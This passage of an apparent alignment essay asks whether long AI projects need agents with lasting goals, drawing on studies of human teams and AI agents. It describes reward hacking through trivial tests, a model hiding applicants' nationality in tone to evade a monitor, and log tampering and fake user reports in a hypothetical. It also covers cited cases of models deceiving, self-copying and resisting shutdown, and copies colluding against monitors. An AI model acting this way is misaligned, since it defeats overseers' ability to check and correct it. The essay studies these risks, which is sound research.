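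The method broke down on more open-ended projects. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine, 2017) examines why, using a study of 22 workers in six web development teams. These teams relied on written workflows to keep the work directed at the goal. The workflows helped people coordinate, but they often made the goal harder to reach by keeping workers from changing the plan when the work called for it.

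The group's next design put a person in charge. For *Flash Organizations* (2017), Valentine, Retelny and colleagues recruited three leaders or groups of leaders from outside the research team and gave each a budget and six weeks. One was a medical student who wanted an app for ambulance crews to send reports to a hospital before they arrived. The leaders hired 93 people through software that typically filled a job in about 14 minutes, and the median task took three hours. Anyone could propose a change to the plan, and the person one level up decided whether to accept it.

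All three organizations finished, and outside experts judged the products to be of at least average quality. Their plans had changed 566 times.

| Product | Spending | Changes to the plan | From leaders | From team leads | From other workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance app | $46,191 | 335 | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| Storytelling card game | $6,650 | 113 | 21% | 48% | 31% |
| Workshop-planning website | $36,604 | 118 | 67% | 18% | 15% |

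Many of these changes were small, such as adding time to a task, but nobody could have planned for others. Early users of the ambulance app showed that it had to handle more severe injuries. The student sketched new screens, and the team leads turned the sketches into 15 tasks. The student also wondered whether the app complied with medical privacy law. When he couldn't find an expert on the hiring site, he paid a security engineer in Egypt to learn the law. Someone responsible only for a three-hour programming task would have had little reason to ask about privacy law.

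The flash organizations are good evidence against the strong reading, because people with short, narrow jobs did most of the skilled work. They fit the middle reading, since each had a leader who wanted the product from start to finish. But testing that reading would require a comparison group with the same software and no leader. The ambulance app also shows that the person who holds the goal doesn't have to do most of the replanning, because the student proposed only 7% of the changes, though some of the most important ones began with him.

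### Agents that begin each session without a memory

A language model can take into account only as much text as fits in its "context window," and a large software project can fill that window many times over. Developers have borrowed from human workflows to get around this limit. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviewed 107 papers for ways to divide work among people that might also suit a chain of language-model steps.

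Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares such agents to engineers working in shifts, each of whom arrives remembering nothing of the shift before. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked Claude to build a copy of the company's chat website over many sessions, the work went wrong in two ways. Sometimes an agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of room in its context window, leaving a half-written feature that the next agent had to decipher. Later in a project, an agent would sometimes see that a lot already worked and declare the job finished.

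Anthropic's solution begins with an "initializer" agent, which turns the user's request into a list of features that the finished product must have. The list for the chat website had more than 200 features, such as a button that opens a new conversation, and included steps for checking each one. The initializer marks every feature as failing. In each later session, an agent makes some progress, leaves the code working, and records what it did in a progress file. The next agent reads that file and the code's change history before it starts. According to AI Engineer (2026), Anthropic's team stored the list in a structured data format partly because its models were less likely to overwrite the list in that form. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) adds that the agents tested features in a real web browser.

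Here a file and a set of tests preserve the goal between sessions. Without them, the agent that declared the job finished had only a short request to tell it what the user wanted, and the product looked fairly complete. The list solved this by showing what was unfinished, and no agent had to care what would happen after its session ended. This resembles the ten-minute relay with better notes, except that an agent's shift is long enough to understand the problem and fix something.

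In a March 2026 follow-up, Anthropic divided the work among three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator built the product, and an evaluator used it as a customer would and reported problems. The engineer who designed the system told the planner to avoid technical detail, because a mistake in the specification would spread to everything built from it. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed on written criteria for completing it. One stage of building a program for making video games had 27 criteria.

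A single agent given the same request produced a game maker whose characters did not respond to the controls. The three-agent version produced a game that worked, with some flaws, at more than 20 times the cost. Each version ran only once on this request, so the comparison is weak evidence about how much the extra structure helps in general. In a later run, three agents built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator found that the record button turned on and off without recording anything, and sent the work back.

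People contributed more to this than the running time suggests. Claude was a poor evaluator at first. It would find a real problem, then reason that it was minor and approve the work. The engineer read its logs, looked for judgments he disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions. He repeated this several times before the grading seemed reasonable to him. He was absent while the agents built the music program, but the evaluator's instructions reflected his standards.

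The harness also became simpler as the models improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush to finish as it neared what it took to be its memory limit, so Anthropic had to replace it regularly with a fresh agent. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also removed the division into stages, and the generator still worked coherently for more than two hours. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these go out of date. A list or schedule that was essential for one model may be unnecessary for the next, so any single harness is poor evidence of what long work requires.

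### Sixteen agents and one compiler

The clearest case of a test keeping work directed at a goal is a project that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). Carlini set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates code people write into instructions a computer can run. They started from scratch and had no internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of about $20,000. The compiler could build Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, for three kinds of processor.

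The new compiler couldn't fully replace an existing one. It relied on GCC, a widely used free compiler, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran slowly. Near the end, new features often broke old ones. But building a compiler is serious engineering, and no agent worked on this one for more than a small part of the two weeks.

Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. Carlini used no planner or manager and left the choice of task to the agents, which usually took the next most obvious one. To claim a task, an agent wrote a short file naming it, so that the others would choose something else. It then fixed the problem, merged its work with the other agents' and released the claim.

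This worked while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each failure gave some agent a job. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which was in effect one large test. All 16 ran into the same error, fixed it, and overwrote one another's solutions. Carlini then changed the test to compile most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the result failed, the fault was somewhere in that selection. Each agent had a different selection, so they could work on different errors again.

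For most of the project, the tests filled the role that a mind has under the middle reading, keeping the target fixed through thousands of small surprises and showing each newcomer what remained to be done. When the arrangement failed, a person who wanted the compiler noticed and repaired it. Carlini wrote that the tests had to be almost perfect, because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem. Few ten-year programs have such tests. Developers can check a compiler against GCC in seconds, but the kidney-drug company has no finished drug to compare its own with.

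### Flat teams, planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes software for writing code with AI, compared ways of organizing much larger groups of agents. Its first approach, described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), gave all agents equal status and had them coordinate through a shared file. Each agent locked the file while choosing a task, but some kept it locked too long or never unlocked it, which slowed twenty agents to the pace of two or three.

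Cursor replaced the locks with a better system, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None of them took responsibility for a hard problem or for making the whole product work, and the project could go on for a long time without real progress.

The company then separated planning from doing. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas. Each worker took one task and ignored everything else until it was done. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Hundreds of agents worked this way on a web browser for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Outside developers who tried the published code soon complained that many versions of it would not compile, so the line count is better evidence that the agents could keep working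 than that their work succeeded. In another trial, agents spent over three weeks converting part of Cursor's product from one programming framework to another.

These trials were not controlled experiments, and Cursor changed other things along the way, including the models and the instructions. But the compiler project helps explain why the flat teams failed. Carlini's agents also had equal status, and they did well as long as the tests divided the work into pieces that one agent could finish. Without such tests, somebody has to identify the hard parts and assign them. Cursor's agents evidently didn't do this, though Houbolt did something similar for Apollo without anyone assigning it to him.

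The planners resemble the goal-holder of the middle reading, but Cursor still had to start them afresh periodically, because agents that ran for a long time drifted from the goal or became fixed on a narrow part of it. A new planner that read the original instructions could follow them more faithfully than one that had been working for days. We would expect the opposite if a long project depended on one mind remembering why it began. This is what one might expect of Drexler's open agencies, where roles last even if their occupants change. The people at Cursor supplied the instructions and changed the organization when it failed.

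### A principal investigator that exists only in meetings

People can test software unusually quickly. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried an AI team on a biological problem. The aim was to modify existing nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to attach to newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

The team had an AI "principal investigator," which chose three AI specialists: an immunologist, a computational biologist and an expert in machine learning. Another agent acted as critic. In meetings, the specialists commented in turn, and the principal investigator summed up and made decisions. The researchers often ran the same meeting several times in parallel, which no human laboratory could do, and had the principal investigator merge the results. The agents decided to start from four known nanobodies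 and wrote code that combined three existing software tools to choose mutations.

The work produced 92 designs, which human scientists made and tested. More than 90% could be produced in a usable form. Two looked promising because they attached better to a recent variant and still attached to the original virus, though they are a long way from a treatment. The agents wrote about 99% of the words in the project's discussions.

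The remaining 1% mattered a great deal, because people chose the problem, divided the project into phases, wrote the agenda for each meeting and decided which earlier summaries the agents would see. They also ran the experiments. The AI principal investigator was instructed to maximize the scientific impact of its work, but it was active only during meetings, and its only record of previous meetings was the summaries. It made many of the decisions that a human principal investigator would make, but only the human researchers wanted the result between meetings, which is what matters most for the middle reading.

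This is useful evidence that leadership can be split into separate jobs. An AI system can choose methods and settle disagreements as a bounded task, even when its title is principal investigator. But the project needed only one round of designs before the laboratory results came in. The people who wrote the agendas would have had to do much more in a program that spent several years interpreting disappointing results and deciding whether the original problem was still worth solving.

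### How agents lose an assigned goal

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well an agent keeps a goal during a long task. They had agents trade shares in a simulation, gave them one goal, and then put them under pressure to pursue another. In some versions, the agent spent a period working toward a different goal and was then supposed to return to the original one.

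Every model drifted from its goal to some degree. Even in the hardest setting, the best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Models tended to drift as the record of their earlier actions grew longer and they became more likely to repeat those actions. An agent that had bought one kind of share fifty times would be inclined to buy it again, even though this now went against its instructions.

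*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation and found that newer models did better, mostly keeping their goals under pressure. But when the researchers started them partway through, with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. GPT-5.1 was the only model tested that consistently returned to the stated goal.

The result matters for the session designs because a relay of agents depends on this kind of record. Even if the written target is intact, a new agent also sees what its predecessors did and may treat their behavior as the better guide. People do this too. A chemist who inherits three years of notebooks on making a drug more potent may keep increasing its potency after the company's priority has changed to safety. It partly helps to give the newcomer the target and the current state of the work but leave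 out most of the history, as Anthropic's progress files and Cursor's fresh starts do to some extent.

Agents can also fail at long work for reasons other than limited memory. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending-machine business. All the models had runs that went badly wrong, for instance because the agent misunderstood when a delivery would arrive and never recovered. These failures had no clear connection to when the context window filled up. The models tested are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a larger memory would be enough.

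A team can also neglect an aim that each member would respect when working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues gave software and consulting tasks to single agents and to teams, and found that the teams could act less safely. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked for problems less often, and when they noticed one, they were more likely to ignore it or pass it to someone else.

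Naming an agent as safety lead reliably helped, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team to follow. Giving the agents a group chat or having them criticize one another's work did not reliably help. A team therefore seems able to keep a shared aim from disappearing either by assigning responsibility for it to a role or by setting it out in a written target.

These agents looked after safety within a task, and the result doesn't require the safety lead to care about the project next month. But it helps explain the trouble with Cursor's flat teams. Communication alone may not keep a group on target if every member can assume the difficult part belongs to someone else. The result also complicates Drexler's proposal, because dividing work among agents could remove one danger while creating another, unless somebody designs the division with responsibility in mind.

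### How far the present evidence goes

AI agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could when most of these systems appeared. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, estimates that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

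If that pace continued, the figure would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 6.2 doublings (log<sub>2</sub>(2,000/27)), which would take less than two years. The extrapolation is risky because METR finds that ability is becoming harder to measure, but it still means that no argument should depend on agents being unable to do long tasks.

The 27 hours is how long the work would take a skilled person. An agent may finish much sooner, so it may not have to keep a goal even that long. If AI systems can compress a year of programming into a day, some work that used to need someone to hold the goal over a long period may fit into a single session. But faster thinking doesn't remove the wait for events in the outside world, so the final trial of a kidney drug would still take years.

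Agents have also improved at work that people often regard as the principal investigator's own. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested the ability to choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same in every case, ran them. Compared with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts, Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. This is good evidence that an agent can have what scientists call taste without years of commitment to a problem. But people chose the eight problems, and taste in choosing a problem may be harder to separate from wanting an answer.

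Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

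Some of these faults are failures of persistence, since a researcher who badly wanted the right answer would probably not stop at the first attempt. But a model could also stop there because it fails to detect that the attempt is poor, and its tendency to favor its own work suggests this is at least part of the problem. Wanting the result more would not help an agent that mistakes a bad result for a good one, as Joseph Weber's career shows.

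This evidence gives Soares's claim some support. The agents that now finish day-long tasks find errors, abandon approaches that fail and return to the same target, which is what Soares means by wanting. The changes to Anthropic's harness also fit his view, because the model increasingly provides the persistence that the harness once had to supply through stages and forced restarts.

But this wanting may last no longer than the task, and in every system described here it began with instructions that someone else wrote. A Claude agent given a different list of features would presumably have worked just as hard on that one, which fits Christiano's point that changing the prompt can change what a system pursues. We can't tell from success at a 27-hour task whether an agent wants the compiler to exist or only wants to do well in the present session, because it would fix the same errors either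 way.

To try to tell them apart, researchers could have an agent work on a project for a day, then assign it something unrelated while leaving it access to the old project and a record of an unfinished feature. An agent that wanted only to complete its assigned task would leave the feature alone. One that neglected the new assignment to finish the feature would be acting on a goal that had outlasted its instructions. A single trial would prove little, since an agent might return to old work from habit, but researchers could vary how much the agent lost by returning and see whether it still did.

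The middle reading needs a different trial, in which the target stops making sense. Suppose a team of agents is building a compiler for a new chip, and in the second week its files include a message that the manufacturer has canceled the chip. The agents can still complete their tasks and pass every test, and nobody outside the team would intervene for the rest of the month. If an agent checked whether the tests still served their purpose and stopped the work, the researchers could then remove the planner, the specification and the memory files one at a time to find out which had made that possible.

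## How AI systems differ from an organization's staff

A postdoc who spends two years at the kidney-drug company and an AI agent that spends two hours on a compiler each do a bounded part of a longer project, but the differences between them affect how much we can learn about the agent from the postdoc. Some suggest that AI systems may be easier than people to keep on a short horizon, while others make the evidence from human organizations less reassuring than it first seems.

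### Short jobs and long ambitions

A postdoc who leaves after two years may still want a professorship in year eight and a good reputation in her field for the rest of her life. Those wishes explain much of what makes her useful. She repeats a surprising experiment because a retraction would hurt her in her next job, and she trains her replacement because she will need a reference. Crémer's theory of careers relies on similar wishes, since its workers make an effort now to benefit themselves later.

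Short tenure is therefore poor evidence of short-term motives. Turnover in laboratories still counts against the strong reading, but it doesn't show that people with no lasting goals could do the same work, because laboratories employ hardly any such people.

This matters because an AI could scheme without caring about the drug. Any goal that extends beyond the training episode might be enough, and a career is roughly that kind of goal. A postdoc may work hard for years on a problem her principal investigator chose, mainly to get a laboratory where she can choose her own problems. Nobody minds, because she is open about it and a laboratory gives her little power over anyone else. An AI that behaved well in training to gain freedom later, and hid that motive, would fit Carlsmith's description of a schemer.

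An AI may have no ambitions beyond its current session. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler points out that every intelligence we knew before AI came from evolution, which eliminated creatures that failed to preserve themselves. Developers select models for how well they do tasks, and a model's own survival isn't part of the training objective. If an AI wants nothing beyond its current session, it has no reason to hide a failed experiment to protect its reputation, or to resist being replaced. But its employer also can't motivate it with a promotion or the threat of a bad reference.

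It might also be less able. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. They use "want" in Soares's purely behavioral sense. In that sense, the agents that wrote a compiler in short sessions may have wanted nothing beyond their tasks.

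We can't be sure that AI systems have no goals beyond the ones they're given. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith mentions cases of models deceiving people, trying to copy themselves out of their developers' control, or resisting being shut down. He thinks most of these models were pursuing goals that people could recognize from the prompt or the task, but he allows that some may have had an intrinsic drive toward power or survival.

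### Hiring a goal and training one

When the drug company's founder hires a chemist, the chemist's values are mostly settled, and the founder can ask former employers about them. A job can change what people want, as the Army hopes West Point will, but training can shape a model's goals from the start. A developer who trains a model on long projects therefore has to ask what goals the training will produce, as well as what goals the projects need. Human organizations provide evidence mainly about what goals the projects need.

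In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith considers training a model on long episodes, such as a month each. This training penalizes the model for ignoring the effects of its actions within the month. But Carlsmith notes that it puts no direct pressure on the model to care about anything after the episode, whether the episode lasts five minutes or a year.

He still thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that a model's goals may consist of many habits of attention, beliefs and rules of thumb rather than a single target. A model trained on month-long episodes will have had more practice at thinking about distant consequences and will predict them better, so less has to change before it becomes a schemer. More speculatively, it may also think more about events after the episode, which would make it easier for it to form goals about them.

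Carlsmith also has what he calls a very hazy intuition that a model trained to care about the next year is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes. He doesn't know how to justify it. Even if an unlimited goal is simpler than a limited one, that wouldn't explain why the length of the limit matters, since "a month" isn't clearly more complicated than "five minutes."

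Long episodes also slow down training. If each episode lasts a year, ten successive rounds of learning take ten years, however many copies of the model run at once. Developers who want a model to maximize next year's profit will therefore probably reward promising behavior before the year is over. The model might then learn to pursue profit, or only to please whoever gives the rewards.

Carlsmith compares this to an employee's performance reviews. If a supervisor is very good at judging whether this month's work will lead to long-term profit, and is hard to manipulate, an employee may do best by aiming directly at profit and never thinking about the supervisor. That is an excellent result for a company, but it means that good long-range supervision could give an AI the lasting goals its developer is trying to avoid. A less accurate supervisor might miss the harm that a profitable plan will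 do to others, and so reward a goal that nobody intended.

The difference does give developers one advantage over employers. They can at least try to train a model that has no wish for a career, whereas a company cannot remove that wish from a chemist.

### Tampering that comes to light later

Christiano described how lasting goals could arise even if every task were short. He made this argument in the same reply to Barak and Edelman in which he criticized their use of executives' test scores.

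Suppose a company trains an AI to write code for its website. The company could judge the code by reading it and asking the AI to explain its choices, or by running it, monitoring the servers and seeing what users say in the first hour. Christiano expects companies to feel pressure to use the second method, because running an engineer's code is a very good way to evaluate it, especially when the engineer is better than the person judging. But this also rewards an AI for making the first hour look good, for instance by tampering with the error logs or faking reports from users.

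Some weeks later, the company notices that customers aren't coming back and discovers the tampering. The obvious fix is to label these cases as bad behavior and train the model on them. The model may then learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering in ways the company would later catch. In the second case, the company has created an AI whose goals extend to what people will discover next month, although the company only wanted an hour's work from it.

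Christiano illustrated this with a group of AI systems of which 5% have long-term goals. A variant with invented numbers shows why late checks can favor them:

| Type of model | At the start | After three rounds of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tampers whenever it pays within the hour | 90 | 0.7 |
| Never tampers | 5 | 5 |
| Has long-term goals, and holds back because of later checks | 5 | 5 |

Each round removes 80% of the models that tamper. The models with long-term goals grow from 5% of the group to about 47%, because the checks can't distinguish them from the honest ones. Real training usually adjusts a single model instead of discarding members of a group, so the figures show only the direction of the effect.

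The company has lengthened what Carlsmith calls the episode, because outcomes weeks later now affect training. A goal that extended only to the last check would still fall within the episode. But if the company keeps moving the last check later, it will have to retrain a model with such a goal each time, while a model whose goal has no time limit will already pass. Christiano fears that developers will train out every failure they can correct until only those they can't correct remain.

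Employers face a similar problem, because firing everyone they catch cheating leaves them with both their honest staff and their most careful cheats. But most firms start with many people who are honest for reasons unrelated to the firm, and a developer can't assume the same of its AI systems.

One reader doubted that companies would let this happen, since a business whose AI fakes its records suffers much of the harm itself, unlike a business that pollutes the air. Christiano agreed that companies would probably adopt an easy technical solution if one existed. Without one, he expected strong pressure to train away whatever was hurting profits. He guessed, very roughly, a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using the methods of the time.

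The mechanism doesn't depend on long projects, so evidence that people can finish them without lasting goals doesn't help rule it out. Developers could keep late discoveries out of training and use them only to test models, which would preserve a reliable warning but not fix the fault. They could also go back to judging the work on paper and try to improve that method.

### Rewarding one step at a time

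Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built a training method on that idea, *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). It is meant to prevent "multi-step reward hacking," in which a model uses one action to set up an undeserved reward for a later one.

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a model by reward, favors actions that lead to the largest total reward. If *r*<sub>1</sub> is the reward for the present step and *r*<sub>2</sub> and *r*<sub>3</sub> are the rewards for the next two, training favors the action with the highest expected value of

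*r*<sub>1</sub> + *γr*<sub>2</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>3</sub> + …

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops all the later terms and favors the action with the highest value of

*r*<sup>I</sup> + *r*<sup>A</sup>

where *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward for this step and *r*<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer must make the estimate without seeing how the action turns out.

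Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The first step earns 0.9 whether the tests are thorough or easy. The second earns 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1.0 if they are easy. With *γ* set to 1, ordinary training gives a total of 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for easy ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, both choices earn 0.9, so the model gains nothing by making its later work easier.

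Farquhar and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Gemini wrote ten tests and then a program, which earned reward for passing them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests and earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, it earned lower rewards and wrote better programs. The setting is somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told Gemini to act as a bad programmer at first so that training had something to improve.

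In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan after seeing only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to pass the information on through its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance stayed the same, at about the best score possible without using nationality.

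The monitor may have had little to do with this. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid nationality in the tone. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can create a hidden signal between two steps, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the model to hide it.

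The third experiment used a much simpler program in a small grid world. The program was supposed to push one block into a hole, where a camera would detect it and end the episode. Programs trained to look far enough ahead learned to cover the camera with one block and then collect a reward for each block they pushed in. The MONA program pushed in one block and stopped. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's estimates, programs had to look further ahead to do well. But even with large errors, there was a planning distance at which programs did well without cheating.

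MONA resembles the way the drug company's head of research manages a chemist. He asks each year whether her work has brought the drug nearer, and her pay doesn't depend on the final trial. But the chemist remembers last year and expects another review next year. She might set herself easy targets now so that she can beat them later, which is the human equivalent of an AI writing easy tests. A manager can't remove that incentive for a person, but MONA removes it for an AI because later reviews don't affect the training reward for an earlier choice.

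Like Carlsmith's billion-dollar example, the method also depends on an overseer who can see far ahead, so it moves the long-range judgment to the overseer without showing that the project can do without it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer who needs help could consult a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But traders who noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary might correctly predict a high reward for it, and the overseer would then approve the cheating without understanding why the predicted reward was high.

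The drawback is that the model won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would find it difficult or impossible to learn such a move. Similarly, many of the senior engineers at NASA in 1961 would have given a low score to Houbolt's plan for reaching the Moon.

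MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. It removes one incentive for longer schemes, but a model could still pursue them for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and did not recommend it for the models of early 2025 because it can reduce performance. The language-model experiments had only two steps each, so they show that the idea can work but not that anyone could run a ten-year program with it.

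### Many workers from one model

The drug company separates the people who run a trial from the people who check it. This works partly because the two groups want different things. A dishonest trial manager would have to find a statistician willing to help, and the first one asked might report the request.

If two AI workers are copies of one model, they may share whatever goals training gave it. A copy with an improper goal might be able to coordinate with the other just by recognizing it as a copy and predicting what it would do, without having to persuade it. Narrow roles would still limit what each copy could do alone, but would offer less protection against copies acting together.

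But two copies can have the same kind of goal without being allies. If each wants a high score for its own session, the checker does best by catching the trial manager's mistakes. The danger is greater if both want the same outcome in the world, such as the drug's approval. Carlsmith also notes that instances of an instruction-following AI will often receive different instructions and so pursue different outcomes.

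In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that people can design organizations of AI systems to make collusion unlikely. He says collusion requires cooperation toward a shared improper goal, and that a sensible design gives the systems diverse training, limited ways to communicate, and opposing roles as competitors, critics and monitors. The organization could then be trustworthy even if some of its members were not.

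Diverse training probably matters most here. Suppose a monitor misses one bad plan in ten. Three monitors with independent errors will together miss only one in a thousand, but three copies that make exactly the same mistakes will still miss one in ten, even if each is told to be a fierce critic. A company that wants the benefit of opposing roles should measure how often its monitors fail on the same cases.

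Limiting communication between models is difficult. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing MONA's approval for a loan summary on the decision a frozen model, one that was no longer learning, made after reading it. The model writing the summaries soon learned again to hide the applicant's nationality in their tone, which influenced the frozen model's decisions. This required no agreement or goal on the frozen model's part, and it happened even though that model had a separate role and saw only a short summary.

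Copies of an AI system have an advantage over human staff in that a careful test of one copy is good evidence about all the others in similar circumstances, whereas a company learns little about one chemist by interviewing another.

### When competitors want more ambitious AI

Carlsmith expects companies to have strong incentives to build AI systems with lasting goals, even if long-horizon work doesn't require them. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Can we just make it lazy?* that AI companies are unlikely to build unambitious systems in such a competitive industry. In the forum discussion *Shouldn’t we expect that ultimately the only thing selected for is mostly caring about long run power?*, one contributor suggests that selection among AI systems could favor patience and long-term strategy, as well as particular values.

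Human firms offer mixed evidence on whether long-horizon work needs people who hold the goal throughout. Investors give new managers a stake in the later result, but share prices tended to rise after an old founder's death. A company also has to survive in the short term to benefit from its long-term plans.

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his 2025 essay, argues that competition doesn't have to produce the most dangerous kind of AI. Customers may want results in a few years, but not many will pay for an AI that tries to shape the whole future. Short-horizon systems could also do many useful jobs, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behavior. For work that does require years of steering, he suggests an AI that pursues a distant result only because it was instructed to.

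He compares such an AI to a virtuous person who works tirelessly to save children's lives because virtue requires it in that situation. The AI would check whether each action follows its instructions and reject any that doesn't. It wouldn't disobey today in order to obey more often next year. If instructed to shut down, it would do so, even though it could then follow no further instructions.

Carlsmith thinks this kind of motive can be slightly wrong without leading to disaster. Suppose training gives an AI a concept that matches human honesty in ordinary cases but differs in strange ones. If the AI uses the concept only to reject dishonest actions, it may still reject nearly all the dangerous ones. Similarly, an image classifier can recognize cats reliably without seeing them as people do. The risk is greater if the AI tries to fill the future with as much of its version of honesty as possible,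 because it then benefits from finding cases where its concept differs from ours and has a reason to seek power.

He concedes that the two parts of the design conflict. An AI that is very good at reaching a distant goal will tend to find ways around its limits. If it won't lie, for example, it may find a harmful plan that involves no lies. An AI is also dangerous if it gives the limits too little weight and useless if it gives them too much.

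In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, also from the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued that trying to make an AI both very capable and very willing to accept correction will probably ruin at least one of those qualities. They write that solving hard problems means finding strategies nobody anticipated and getting around obstacles, and that a programmer's safeguards are obstacles too.

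The best recent argument on their side is Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, published in December 2025, a month after Carlsmith's essay. Gillen asks readers to imagine building a new type of cargo ship that they can test only on a lake. Testing will reveal leaks and bad handling, which the builders can fix. But the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Once it passes every test on the lake, more testing there will not make it any safer, so the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs.

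Gillen thinks AI developers don't have such a theory. They can train away the bad behavior they notice, but they don't know whether they have removed its cause. His equivalent of the storm is an AI that has worked on ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. A habit of deferring to people might last through all the tests but disappear once the AI examined it closely.

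Carlsmith is hopeful because current models already follow instructions fairly well in situations that differ from their training. He thinks that if AI systems of intermediate ability do about as well, people could use them to make later ones safer. Those who share Yudkowsky and Soares's view answer that this evidence is about the wrong systems. Steven Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) explains that they are most concerned about far more capable systems that would work differently, rather than today's language models or slightly better ones.

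How a company organizes long work affects which of these arguments applies to it. If it gives each stage of the drug program to a new session of a fixed model, with a short file of notes, the model in year eight will be close to the one the company tested in year one. That favors Carlsmith's argument, although notes can carry bad habits forward, as the trading experiments showed. If the company keeps one AI running for ten years because the AI learns from everything it does, the system will eventually be very different from the one that passed the tests, and Gillen's ship is the better comparison.
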